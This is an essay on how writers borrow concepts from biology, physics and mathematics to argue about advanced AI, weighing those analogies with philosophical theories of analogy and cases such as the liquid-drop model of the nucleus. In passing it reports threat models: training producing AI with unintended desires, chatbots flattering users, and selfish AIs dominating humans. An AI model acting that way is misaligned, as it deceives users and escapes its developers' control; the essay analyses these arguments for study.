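# Borrowing scientific concepts in arguments about advanced AI: when it is justified

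## What is being borrowed, and for what purpose?

People who argue about the future of artificial intelligence often borrow terms from older sciences. They describe AI systems as evolving, call training optimisation, warn of an intelligence explosion, and appeal to entropy to show which futures are likely. These terms come from biology, mathematics, nuclear physics and thermodynamics, where they have long been used with exact meanings. Some writers on AI use them only as convenient names, while others base a prediction of human extinction partly on the comparison. The practice is widespread. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* lists 55 analogies for AI, including "evolutionary process" and "optimization process".

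*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a typical example. Yudkowsky and Soares expect superhuman AI to wipe out humanity unless governments stop its development. They write that squirrels hoard nuts without knowing that this helps them survive the winter and breed. Ancestral squirrels with a slight urge to hide food survived more winters, so the urge spread. Humans like sugar for a similar reason. Sweet food once provided scarce calories, and people still crave it now that factories supply more than is good for them.

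Yudkowsky and Soares argue that gradient descent, the usual method of training AI, also strengthens whatever inner machinery most easily produces useful behaviour. They therefore expect a very capable AI trained this way to end up wanting strange things that nobody asked for. On their account, the people who train an AI are in the same position as natural selection and cannot control the design as an engineer would.

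### Some terms from AI

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions, arranged in layers, that turn an input (such as a stretch of text) into an output (such as a guess at the next word). What a network does depends on its parameters, adjustable numbers that nobody sets by hand. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 126 layers and about 405 billion parameters.

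Training sets a network's numerical parameters, usually by gradient descent. The network processes a batch of examples, and a formula scores its outputs. The training program then calculates how much a slight change to each parameter would have improved or worsened the score. It shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that improves the score, then repeats the process with new batches a vast number of times.

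In reinforcement learning, a system tries something and receives a reward based on the result, rather than copying correct answers. The reward might be a thumbs-up from a human rater, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. Chatbots that flatter their users are a mild case. Yudkowsky and Soares trace the flattery to training that often reinforced it, and take it as an early sign of the squirrel's condition.

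### What the squirrel passage takes from biology

Philosophers call the field that a concept comes from the "source" and the field it is applied to the "target." Here, evolutionary biology is the source and the training of neural networks is the target.

The passage borrows two things. The first is a description of a process, blind adjustment that acts on outward behaviour. Anyone can check this description against the training algorithm, and its truth doesn't depend on any facts about animals. The second is the result that, in squirrels and humans, a process of this kind produced creatures whose wants differ from what the process favoured. Biologists can observe this result in animals, but nobody has observed it in a superhuman AI, so the prediction has to rely on the similarity between the two processes and on any early signs in present systems.

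### Four strengths of borrowing

A borrowing can commit its author to very little or to a great deal. The word "evolution" turns up at every level of commitment.

At its weakest, a borrowed word is only a *label*, which names something in the target but carries no inference. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models, and reported that models there "evolve" from multilingual support towards English only. Replacing "evolve" with "change" would not alter the finding, because it rests on the descriptions that developers attach to their models.

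Laufer and colleagues also took the label literally, which is less common. They treated each model's descriptive data as its DNA and drew family trees linking models to their fine-tuned versions (copies trained further for a particular use). If offspring are copies with small random mutations, a model should resemble its parent more than its siblings, because it is one step from its parent and two steps from each sibling. On average, though, siblings were more alike than parent and child. Laufer and colleagues attribute this to fast, directed mutations, since different developers who adapt the same model tend to change the same things in the same way.

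An *analogical argument*, in the form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), infers that because the source resembles the target in certain known respects and has some further feature, the target has that feature too, or one like it. The squirrel passage has this form, so any relevant difference between breeding and training can weaken it. Yudkowsky and Soares name some of these differences themselves in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, on the same website. Natural selection had to fit everything it built into a genome of about 750 megabytes, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly. They argue that the genome's small size helps explain why humans became capable of real friendship and honesty, since a gene that makes a true friend is simpler than a complete guide to faking one, and that AI training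 has no such pressure towards the simpler solution. They therefore use the similarities to predict that AI will have stray desires and the differences to predict that it will lack the better human ones, two compatible predictions that need separate justification.

Both those who warn that AI might dominate humans and those who doubt it argue from biology. The computer scientist Stuart Russell describes a "gorilla problem": humans came to dominate gorillas by being cleverer, and a cleverer AI might come to dominate humans. *The Selfish Machine*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that natural selection shaped both humans and gorillas, and that an AI with a different origin would have no obvious reason to want dominance.

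A *shared model* is one set of equations that describes both source and target. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) starts from a standard biological model. Each type of organism has a fitness, which is the rate at which it reproduces, and a table gives the probability that a parent of one type has offspring of another. If offspring always match their parents, average fitness rises in each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the average fitness. This is a version of Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection.

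Harris then changes the assumptions that fail for AI systems that design their successors. Biological mutations are small, random and roughly reversible, but a program that writes its own successor may change nearly everything at once, and the line will practically never return to an earlier design. He therefore replaces the table with an endlessly branching tree of possible programs. Humans still control fitness, which now means the computing resources they allot to each program's descendants. In this model average fitness need not rise, and it can even fall towards zero if each program in a line designs a worse one. To show that it climbs to the highest reachable value, Harris also has to assume that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some minimum chance of leaving a "locked" copy of itself. A reader who doubts the result can check whether real AI systems satisfy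 each assumption.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) applies an existing model of selection under shared risk to lineages of AI systems. Copies of one AI share the same parameters, so one fault can affect them all at once, and modellers must decide what counts as an individual before they can apply the equations.

Two processes can also have less in common than a shared equation suggests. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) fits natural selection, gradient descent and Bayesian updating (the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence) into a single formula. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) describes a well-known equation of population genetics as "literally gradient ascent", which is gradient descent with the sign reversed. These are real mathematical results, but Frank obtains his formula by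 splitting change into parts and naming them, and he says plainly that it is not an empirical hypothesis. The formula would hold equally for a training run that produced a helpful AI and one that produced a murderous AI, so it can't be used to predict which to expect.

In *literal application*, a writer claims that the target meets the source theory's own definition, rather than comparing the two. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety writes that "Darwinism does not depend on biology." His *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) takes three conditions from the geneticist Richard Lewontin and argues that AI systems will meet them all: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants propagate faster than others. Evolutionary biologists have since made a similar argument. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms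 may soon emerge*, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry argued in April 2026 that AI systems may soon satisfy every criterion for genuine Darwinian evolution.

AI systems' lack of DNA and hunger is relevant to an argument by analogy with organisms, but not to the claim that AI systems literally evolve, if the theory requires only variation, resemblance and unequal propagation. Someone who makes the literal claim, however, can conclude only what the theory itself implies. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry accepts that AI systems undergo some form of selection. He denies that this makes them selfish or dangerous, because the outcome depends on what the selection favours and who controls reproduction. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answer that even human-controlled breeding can go wrong, since breeders will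 have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour and may miss rare catastrophic failures.

A single work can borrow a concept in both weak and strong ways. Hendrycks describes web browsers that "evolved" to meet their users' needs, lions that kill their rivals' cubs, and AI populations that satisfy Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. In the browser example, "evolved" is little more than a label. Lewontin's conditions, if they hold, show that selection will act on AI systems, but not that it will favour selfish ones. To support that second claim, Hendrycks uses the lion example and argues that the forces behind animal cooperation would be weak between AIs and humans. His conclusion depends on both claims, so a critic may accept that selection will literally act on AI systems and still reject the conclusion.

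### Three purposes

How much support a borrowing needs also depends on what the author wants from it.

A borrowed concept needs very little justification if it is only used to suggest a hypothesis. Darwin used an analogy with the breeding of domestic animals and plants, but in a letter of 1860, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he claimed only that it made natural selection "in some very slight degree, in itself probable". He expected the serious support to come from the facts that the hypothesis explained. Even a poor analogy can suggest a useful hypothesis, provided that somebody tests it. The genetic analogy for Hugging Face was wrong about siblings, but Laufer and colleagues still used it to decide what to measure.

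An author who borrows a concept to explain an idea already has grounds for that idea. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the language models of 2024 to people with anterograde amnesia, who remember the distant past but not yesterday's conversation. Developers knew the models had this pattern of memory without any help from neurology, so the comparison only has to fit that one fact. Readers may still infer more from it. The Institute for Law & AI cites a 2011 experiment in which people who read about crime as a "beast" recommended law-and-order policies, while people who read about it as a "virus" put more emphasis on public-health measures. A majority of the "virus" readers still favored law and order, but it was a smaller majority than among the "beast" readers.

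A borrowed concept needs the most justification when it is used as evidence for a conclusion, because the comparison is then itself a reason for belief. Such reasons vary widely in strength. Engineers have predicted the stresses in a planned structure by measuring water in a system of pipes. This works because equations of the same form govern ideal fluid flow and twisting under load. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that it was "not unreasonable" to suppose that other planets have inhabitants, since, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. These similarities were real, but Reid had no account of how any of them gives rise to life.

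Authors do not always keep these purposes separate. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend using narrow biological analogies carefully, to build intuition. But they introduce the squirrel to "see what lessons we can learn" about how AI will turn out, and such lessons are useful only as evidence.

### Four concepts and their users

Arguments in these debates rely mostly on four borrowed concepts: evolution, entropy, optimisation and explosion. People with opposite views of AI draw on them.

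Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that wants technology, especially AI, to advance faster. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, one of its founding texts, the pseudonymous Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) argue from thermodynamics that physics favours futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy available to do work) and converts it into entropy. They present life, intelligence and capitalism as products of this tendency and urge people to help it along, in keeping with the "will of the universe".

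The explosion metaphor has also served different purposes. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), the British mathematician I. J. Good opened by declaring that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined this as a machine that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Writers now mostly use the phrase in warnings.

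Unlike the other concepts, optimisation applies literally to AI training, because gradient descent is an optimisation method in the mathematical sense. The borrowing starts when a writer applies the word to the finished AI and infers that the AI will pursue some goal relentlessly.

| Concept | Source field | Meaning in the source | Conclusions about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Thermodynamics and statistical physics | A measure of how many microscopic arrangements of a system fit its large-scale state | Risk: good outcomes are a small share of the possible ones, so AI will miss them without deliberate effort. Accelerationist: physics favours the growth of intelligence, so people should speed it up. |
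| Optimisation | Mathematics | The search for the input that gives a function its highest or lowest value | Risk: a powerful AI will push its goal to extremes, at the expense of what people wanted. |
| Evolution | Biology | Change in a population as heritable variants reproduce at different rates | Risk: selfish AI systems will outcompete the rest. Sceptical: an AI that natural selection did not shape has no reason to seek dominance. |
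| Explosion | Nuclear physics and chemistry | A runaway release of energy; in the nuclear case, each reaction sets off more than one further reaction | Risk: machines that design better machines will soon leave human abilities far behind. Good's own: people should build the first one early. |

When people draw opposite conclusions from the same concept, the difference must come from their other premises, which are often easy to miss. Jezos and bayeslord cite Fisher's theorem as a reason to keep variety high in markets and technologies and to resist central control. Harris derives the theorem from a biological model in which it guarantees rising fitness only if offspring are identical or nearly identical to their parents. New technologies and firms differ from their predecessors much more than that. Also, "fitness" in the theorem means success in reproducing, which may not be good for anyone.

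## When does a likeness between two fields support a conclusion?

Thomas Reid's case for life on other planets and the squirrel argument about AI both infer a further similarity from known ones. Many bad arguments have the same form. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has formulated an acceptable general rule for valid analogical inference, though philosophers and psychologists have proposed many partial criteria. Two episodes from physics, one a failure and the other a limited success, are a fair test of these criteria.

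### Heat as a fluid, the nucleus as a drop

Physicists of the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries found that heat moves through a body much as a fluid moves through a pipe. They concluded from this resemblance that heat was a substance whose total amount never changes. Norton (2021) recounts in *The Material Theory of Induction* that Joule and others had shown by the middle of the nineteenth century that heat can turn into work. Later physicists showed that heat is energy spread in a disorderly way over a body's many particles, not a substance.

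The philosopher Mary Hesse, in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), set out arguments of this kind in two columns. For heat, the table looks like this:

| | Fluid in a pipe (source) | Heat in a body (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Known similarity | Flows from high pressure to low | Flows from high temperature to low |
| Known similarity | Flows faster in proportion to the pressure difference | Flows faster in proportion to the temperature difference |
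| Inferred similarity | Is a substance whose total amount stays constant | Is a substance whose total amount stays constant (false) |

Each column of the table lists the features of one field, and each row pairs similar features. Causal relations hold between features in the same column. For example, what enters one end of a pipe comes out the other because a fluid is a substance. Hesse held that a likeness between two fields supports a conclusion only if something in the source field connects the known features to the inferred one.

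In 1921, John Maynard Keynes named the parts of an analogy. The *positive analogy* is the set of known similarities, and the *negative analogy* is the set of known differences. The *neutral analogy* is the set of features of the source that may or may not have a counterpart in the target. To argue by analogy is to infer that a feature in the neutral analogy is probably a similarity. The conservation of heat was in the neutral analogy until Joule showed that heat is not conserved, which made it a known difference.

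The second case began in 1928–29, when George Gamow, a Russian doctoral student, suggested treating the atomic nucleus as a small drop of water. Molecules in a drop attract one another. Deep inside, the pulls on a molecule cancel, but a molecule near the surface is pulled inwards overall. Creating more surface therefore takes energy, and a drop left alone settles into a sphere. If a nucleus containing A protons and neutrons behaves similarly, its volume is proportional to A, so its radius grows as the cube root of A and its surface energy as A^(2/3).

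A nucleus also contains Z protons, which repel one another electrically. The energy of that repulsion grows as Z² divided by the radius, so its ratio to the surface energy is proportional to Z²/A. According to the model, the slightest disturbance will split a nucleus if Z²/A exceeds 42.2. Uranium-238, with 92 protons, has a value of about 35.6, which is close enough to make fission unsurprising. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch used the drop model in 1939 to explain the new and puzzling discovery of fission, and Niels Bohr and John Wheeler extended the model to give numbers.

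Norton takes his list of similarities and differences from a textbook by the physicists John Blatt and Victor Weisskopf:

| | Liquid drop (source) | Atomic nucleus (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | Volume proportional to the number of molecules | Volume roughly proportional to A |
| Positive analogy | Energy needed to evaporate it proportional to that number, with a surface correction | Energy binding it together roughly proportional to A, with a surface correction |
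| Negative analogy | Repulsion keeps molecules a minimum distance apart | No such limit known |
| Negative analogy | Molecules obey classical mechanics | Protons and neutrons obey quantum mechanics |
| Inferred similarity | Vibrates in set ways when tapped | Has excited states with matching energies (fits poorly) |
| Inferred similarity | Breaks up when unstable | Splits when Z²/A is too high (fits well) |

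Blatt and Weisskopf thought the analogy between a nucleus and a liquid drop was probably "only very superficial", but they tested it. It predicted energies for the excited states that were too far apart, but it predicted the limit for fission well. Physicists have not abandoned the picture, and CERN Courier's *The atomic nucleus* still describes the nucleus as, in general, a drop of quantum liquid, especially when it is as heavy as uranium.

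### Why counting similarities fails

John Stuart Mill thought that if two things agree in nine of their ten known properties, the probability that they agree in any other is 0.9. His only condition was that people know both things fairly well. But the count is unreliable, because anyone can lengthen a list of similarities by dividing one item into three, and people who want to persuade others choose which items to list.

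In 1964 the philosopher Peter Achinstein gave an example of two relations that share three formal properties. The first is "has the same colour as", applied to swans. Every swan has the same colour as itself; if one swan matches another, the second matches the first; and if one swan matches a second and the second matches a third, the first matches the third. The relation "is congruent with", applied to line segments, has the same three properties. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but nobody would infer that congruent line segments do too, because the shared properties have nothing to do with flocking.

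Mill did exclude similarities known to be irrelevant, but that is little help to someone who doesn't know which ones are. In *Modelling Analogical Reasoning*, Votsis describes an edible plant, *Ligularia fischeri*, that looks very much like the poisonous *Caltha palustris*. A forager who doesn't know whether looks bear on edibility could follow Mill's advice and eat the wrong one, and several people in Korea make this mistake every year. By the same reasoning, the number of resemblances between gradient descent and natural selection proves little by itself.

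### Hesse's three conditions

Hesse replaced counting likenesses with three conditions. First, the two fields must share observable features that people could notice before they had a theory of either field, as they noticed that echoes resemble reflections. Second, the known features of the source field must be causally related to the feature that the argument carries over to the other field. Third, the other field must not be known to lack any of the source field's essential properties or causal relations.

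All three conditions are arguably too strict. Norton objects that the demand for observable likeness counts against the fruitful analogy between gravity and electrical attraction, which rests on a shared law. Benjamin Franklin's work is evidence against the causal condition. In 1749 he listed twelve features common to lightning and the laboratory's "electrical fluid", and predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, as they attracted the fluid. He knew of no causal link between the twelve features and this attraction, only a strong correlation, and he asked for an experiment.

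The heat argument met Hesse's conditions until Joule's experiments showed that heat is not conserved. It then failed the last condition, because conservation is central to the theory of fluids. Her conditions therefore gave the right answer, but only after the experiments had refuted the argument's conclusion. For the liquid-drop model of the nucleus, they seem to give the wrong answer. A liquid drop is stable partly because repulsion keeps its molecules apart, and physicists knew of nothing equivalent in the nucleus. Anyone who treated this difference as essential would have had to give up the model that explained fission.

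### Gentner's shared structure

The rules for analogy in Gentner's *Structure-Mapping* (1983) depend only on the form in which knowledge of the two fields is written down, not on its subject matter. Relations are what count, especially those connected by other relations. For example, the Sun is heavier than a planet and attracts it, and together these facts cause the planet to revolve around the Sun. An atom's nucleus is also heavier than an electron and attracts it, so a computer program built on Gentner's theory produces the hypothesis that the electron revolves around the nucleus for the same reason. An analogy is better when the two fields share more of such a connected system, a standard Gentner calls systematicity.

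Gentner's standard can mislead because a difference between two cases sometimes strengthens the argument. In 1993 the planetary scientist Christopher McKay pointed out that microbes live in Antarctica's frozen lakes, so simple life might exist on Mars as well. Present-day Mars is freezing, like Antarctica. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so it matches Antarctica less closely, and by that standard the argument for life there is weaker. But cold hinders life, so ancient Mars was probably a better home for it than present-day Mars.

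Structural overlap could not have distinguished the two physics cases either. Heat flow and fluid flow have closely similar structure, since they obey laws of the same mathematical form, but the conclusion that heat is conserved was still false. These examples don't refute structure mapping as a theory of how people think. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, describes systematicity as a preference that people show when they compare things. She adds that the resulting inferences may be wrong and that people must evaluate them separately, partly by checking them against what they already know about the target. This check would have ruled out conserved heat only after Joule had published.

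### Bartha's critical differences

Most of the objections above to Hesse and Gentner come from the Stanford article by the philosopher Paul Bartha, who has a rival theory, the articulation model. He defends it in a reply to Norton, *Norton's material theory of analogy* (Bartha 2020). Bartha requires two things of an analogy. First, the source must contain a clear connection, which he calls the prior association, between the known features and the further feature. Second, there must be a potential for generalisation, meaning that nobody knows of a compelling reason why the same connection could not hold in the target.

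His favourite illustration comes from geometry. The square has the largest area of all rectangles with the same perimeter. By analogy, the cube should have the largest volume of all boxes with the same surface area. The prior association is a proof. If two adjacent sides add up to a constant c, and one of them is x, the area is x(c − x), which is greatest when x is half of c. The proof uses a formula for area, a formula for perimeter, the assumption that the perimeter is fixed, and a calculus test for a maximum. Boxes have a counterpart to each of these, so the conjecture about the cube is plausible. Rectangles and boxes differ in many ways, but only a difference in something the proof uses would be *critical*.

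This makes the importance of a difference depend on the conclusion being drawn, which Hesse did not do. For example, heat differs from a fluid in that it can turn into work. This difference invalidates the inference that a steam engine must give off as much heat as it takes in. It barely affects an inference about how fast heat travels along an iron bar, where almost none of the heat does any work, so the likeness can still support that inference.

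Bartha's test also accounts for the drop model's mixed record. The limit for fission depends on how a nucleus's energy changes as its shape changes. The energies of the excited states also depend on how the particles move, and the known difference between classical and quantum mechanics is critical to that motion. A physicist of the 1930s who applied the test could have guessed which prediction was more likely to fail. Similarly, the small size of the human genome is part of Yudkowsky and Soares's explanation of friendship, but it plays no obvious part in their explanation of the squirrel's urge to hoard.

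Votsis complains that Bartha counts any correlation as a prior association and gives no way to tell good correlations from bad. Norton objects that somebody still has to judge, without a rule, which features are critical and how much weight to give each consideration. Bartha accepts this and says he never meant the model to be a logic. He pictures an advocate and a moderately sceptical critic arguing over the case, using the model to work out what to argue about.

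### Determination rules

In *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy* (1987), Todd Davies and Stuart Russell looked for the background knowledge that would make an analogical conclusion certain. They imagine that John and Bob each own a 1982 Ford Mustang of the same design, with the same engine and in the same condition. If John's car is worth $3,500, Bob's is probably worth that too, but we can't infer that Bob's car is red because John's is. The two cars are equally similar in both arguments, so the amount of similarity can't explain why only the inference about value works.

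The explanation, they argue, is that people know that make, model, design, engine, condition and year together determine a car's value, and that these don't determine its colour. In the simplest case, a determination rule for features P and Q has this form:

(everything with P has Q) or (nothing with P has Q)

A person can know the rule without knowing which half of it is true. Checking whether one source with P also has Q settles this, and the conclusion about anything else with P then follows with certainty. Someone who already knew that everything with P has Q would not need to check the source. The rule for cars is more general but works the same way. A car's value is some function of the listed features, and a person can use the rule without knowing which function.

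Researchers seldom have a rule stating which features determine the one they want to infer. In 1934 a pharmacologist named Schaumann noticed that meperidine, a new compound, made the tails of mice curve into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He guessed correctly that it would also relieve pain, though he had no list of the features that determine whether a drug does so. In *Determination, uniformity, and relevance* (1988), Davies proposed a weaker, statistical counterpart to the rule, called uniformity, but it too requires prior knowledge of how the features are related.

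The argument about heat depended on a rule that how something flows determines whether it is conserved, and the history of heat shows there is no such rule. The argument about the nucleus depended on a rule that A and Z determine the energy of a nucleus by the same formula as for a charged drop. Nobody knew in 1930 whether this rule held, and it turned out to be only partly true.

### Norton's warranting fact

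John Norton thinks the search for general criteria is a mistake. In his view, an analogical inference is good when a particular fact about the systems, which he calls the fact of analogy, licenses it, so we should judge the inference by investigating that fact. In 1610 Galileo saw bright points on the dark part of the moon that grew and merged with the advancing edge of sunlight, and he inferred that the moon has mountains up to four miles high. The fact of analogy was that straight rays of sunlight cast shadows on the moon, as they do on the Earth. Given that fact, the heights follow by geometry. Norton remarks that the Earth was only a convenient example. Galileo could equally have thought of a face turning towards a lantern, where the light catches the tip of the nose first.

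On this account, the heat argument failed because its warranting fact was false. Examining the argument's form would not have revealed this, and a warning against weak analogies would not have helped, since the analogy looked strong. Work with heat and engines showed that the fact was false. For the drop, Norton identifies a rather bare warranting fact, which is that the energy of a nucleus includes a surface term proportional to A^(2/3) and its vibrations match those of a suitable drop. Blatt and Weisskopf tested this fact directly, without weighing similarities against differences, and found that the part about vibrations was mostly wrong.

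Bartha grants that this fits Galileo well, and that nearly every analogy that proves right rests on some unifying fact. But he objects that people often use an analogy before they know that fact. Mathematicians who guess the result about the cube do not yet have the general theorem that covers both rectangles and boxes, and finding it is often their goal. Some nineteenth-century physicists supposed that atoms give off light as tuning forks give off sound, so they looked for whole-number ratios between the frequencies in hydrogen's spectrum. The ratios weren't there, but the idea was worth trying, even though nobody had independent evidence that atoms behave like tuning forks. If an analogy needs an established warranting fact before it gives any support to a conclusion, these physicists had no reason to look.

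The disagreement shrinks once the purpose of the analogy is clear. Bartha's test is enough to justify running an experiment. But a potential for generalisation means only that nobody has found an obstacle yet, so anyone who wants others to believe the conclusion before any experiment needs something like Norton's fact.

### Worth investigating, or probable?

The word "plausible" obscures this difference because it has two meanings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it can mean that a hypothesis has passed an initial screening and deserves investigation, or that it has a certain degree of probability. Bartha claims only the first kind of plausibility for arguments that pass his test.

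Most analogical arguments can't show that their conclusions are probable, because that requires knowing how often things with the shared features also have the inferred one, in a class that includes the target. A determination rule or a warranting fact would supply that knowledge, but people usually turn to analogy because they lack it. Ignorance also makes Bartha's test easier to pass. The less people know about the target, the fewer critical differences they can point to, so an argument about a little-known system may pass only because nobody has been able to examine the system.

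Whether a hypothesis deserves investigation is partly a separate matter from whether it is likely. *A Pursuit Worthiness Account of Analogies in Science* expresses this in a formula, which in simplified form is:

Value of pursuing H = Pr(H) × V₁ + Pr(not H) × V₀ − C

Pr(H) is the probability that the hypothesis H is true, and C is the resources the work requires. V₁ is the expected value of what investigators would come to believe if H is true, allowing for the chance that the evidence misleads them, and V₀ is the corresponding value if H is false. An analogy can raise the total without changing Pr(H), by showing how to do the work with fewer resources or by making the answer more valuable. A less probable hypothesis can be the better one to pursue if it is easy to refute and the refutation would be informative.

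Gamow's liquid-drop model of the atomic nucleus is the main example. It gave reasonably accurate figures only for the lighter elements, and it had a serious theoretical problem with the electrons that physicists then believed were in the nucleus. By the summer of 1930 Gamow was turning to other things. That year Ernest Rutherford called the model "admittedly imperfect and speculative" but also of much interest, and others took it up. Nyrup argues in *Of Water Drops and Atomic Nuclei* that the analogy justified their work, whether or not they thought the model probable, because it let them apply a well-understood way of modelling to a new field.

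The formula matters for AI because the stakes are so high. If learning whether trained systems acquire unintended desires could help prevent a catastrophe, V₁ is enormous, and even a loose analogy with evolution may justify years of research. But high stakes do not change Pr(H), so a writer who claims that such desires are likely, or that they will lead to extinction, needs a different kind of evidence.

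### Can an analogy confirm a hypothesis?

Some philosophers doubt that an analogy can raise the probability of a hypothesis even slightly. Their argument uses the Bayesian definition of confirmation. Evidence E confirms a hypothesis H, relative to background knowledge K, when

Pr(H | E and K) > Pr(H | K)

that is, when adding E to what people already know makes H more probable. But the facts in an analogical argument are usually old. A physicist who knows both columns of the drop table has E in K already, so the two sides are equal and nothing receives confirmation. If H is a brand-new idea, it may not even have an earlier probability to raise. Nor can the physicist simply adopt a rule of becoming more confident whenever an analogy looks good. Bas van Fraassen showed that people who follow any rule for raising their confidence without new evidence can end up accepting, as fair, a set of bets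 that is certain to lose them money.

One solution, which Wesley Salmon proposed in 1967, is to let the analogy set the starting probability of a new hypothesis. The analogy then shows that the hypothesis is plausible enough to test, and any confirmation comes from observation. Other Bayesians allow people to revise their starting probabilities when they notice a good analogy, but offer no rule for how much. This approach matches how archaeologists reinterpret old finds, but it gives people who disagree about an analogy no agreed way to resolve their disagreement.

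In 2017, Radin Dardashti and colleagues made a more ambitious proposal, which avoids the problem of old evidence by collecting new evidence from the source. They argue that experiments on laboratory systems governed by the same equations as black holes can confirm claims about black holes. Critics answer that nobody knows whether those equations describe black holes.

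## What must be shown before a model or theorem applies in a new field?

Physicists who use a tank of water to study black holes claim that equations of the same form govern both. If so, differences in size, material and appearance matter only where they make those equations false. A shared model therefore requires much less similarity between the two systems than the squirrel argument does, but the model's assumptions must hold in the new system. The same is true when a concept is applied literally, as with Lewontin's conditions for natural selection.

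According to Bailer-Jones, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people judge an analogy by how similar its source and target are, but a model by how well it makes sense of the data about its target.

### Equations that travel

Fishing in the Upper Adriatic fell during the First World War, and predatory fish became more common. The mathematician Vito Volterra explained the change with two equations, in which x is the number of prey and y the number of predators:

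dx/dt = (a − by)x

dy/dt = (kx − c)y

Volterra's predator-prey equations follow from four assumptions. Without predators, the prey multiply in proportion to their number. Without prey, the predators die off in proportion to theirs. Predators reduce the prey's growth rate in proportion to the number of predators, and prey slow the predators' decline in proportion to the number of prey. Alfred Lotka had already reached equations of the same form from general principles that covered chemical reactions as well as living things.

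The philosopher Paul Humphreys called such reusable mathematics a "computational template". Humphreys (2019) argues in *Knowledge Transfer Across Scientific Disciplines* that a scientist can often justify moving a template to a new field without appealing to resemblance. The four assumptions can all be stated without mentioning fish, so anyone who wants to use the equations elsewhere can state what x and y now stand for and check whether the assumptions are true of them. Humphreys holds that the equations have no empirical content until someone does this.

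In 1967 the economist Richard Goodwin used a similar pair of equations for employment and labour's share of national income. High employment pushes up wages, which cuts profits and investment, which lowers employment again. Goodwin saw a likeness between capitalism and Volterra's fish, but he built his equations from economic assumptions, and coefficients that are constant in the fish model vary with other economic quantities in his. Humphreys concludes that the transfer was mainly of skill in solving such equations.

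A good fit to the data is not enough to justify applying a model in a new field. In one model, a network grows one node at a time, and each new node links to an existing one with a probability proportional to the number of links the existing node already has. The number of links per node then follows a power law, in which most nodes have few links and a handful have a great many. Many writers have found a power law in a network and inferred that it grew this way, but the inference is unsafe because other processes also produce power laws. Sidney Redner instead tested the assumption about how new links form, using more than a million citations in the journal *Physical Review*. It held for papers with up to a hundred citations. Humphreys found no conclusive evidence that the assumption is true of the World Wide Web, a standard example of such growth.

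Humphreys' account doesn't explain why scientists choose one template over another. Knuuttila and Loettgers argue in *Magnetized Memories* that successful mathematics usually moves between fields together with a general idea of the kind of phenomenon it describes, a combination they call a "model template". In the physics of magnets, that idea is cooperation, in which many simple parts affect one another and together produce behaviour that no single part shows. A scientist who sees a new system as cooperative has a reason to try the mathematics of magnets on it.

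According to Herfeld's survey, *Model Transfer in Science*, Wybo Houkes and Sjoerd Zwart hold a similar view. They think some equations keep a thin interpretation in every field, such as a generic mechanism they describe, while the details change. Herfeld doubts that one definition of a template will fit every case, since scientists sometimes transfer a bare formula and sometimes a whole way of modelling.

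### From magnets to memory

Knuuttila and Loettgers' main example began as a model of iron. In the model that Ernst Ising published in 1925, a magnet consists of many tiny magnetic moments, or spins, each pointing up (S = +1) or down (S = −1). A number J_ij gives the strength of the interaction between spins i and j. The energy of the whole arrangement is

E = −½ Σ J_ij S_i S_j

where the sum runs over all pairs of different spins and the ½ corrects for counting each pair twice. If J_ij is positive, the energy is lower when the two spins agree. Below a critical temperature most spins line up and the iron is magnetic, while above it heat scrambles them.

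In 1978 David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick adapted the model to spin glasses, which are disordered magnets. Some pairs of spins in a spin glass have lower energy when they match and others when they differ, so no arrangement minimises the energy of every pair. The total energy then has many local minima, which physicists picture as valleys in a landscape. In a local minimum, flipping any single spin would raise the energy.

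John Hopfield, a physicist, wanted to know how a brain recalls a whole memory from a part of it. *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) gives the example of a reference to a 1941 physics paper by Kramers and Wannier. A good memory should retrieve the full reference from "& Wannier, (1941)" or even from a misspelling. A landscape with many valleys suggested a way to do this. If each valley is a memory and a partial memory is a point on the slope above it, the network can recover the whole memory by moving downhill.

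| | In the magnet | In Hopfield's network |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Spin S_i, up (+1) or down (−1) | Neuron V_i, firing (1) or silent (0) |
| Link | Coupling J_ij, a property of the material | Connection weight T_ij from neuron j to neuron i, which depends on the stored memories |
| Influence on one unit | Magnetic field from the other spins | Total input from the other neurons |
| E | Physical energy | A number calculated from the neurons' states and the weights |
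| Local minimum of E | A stable or nearly stable arrangement of spins | A stored memory, or sometimes an unwanted stable state |

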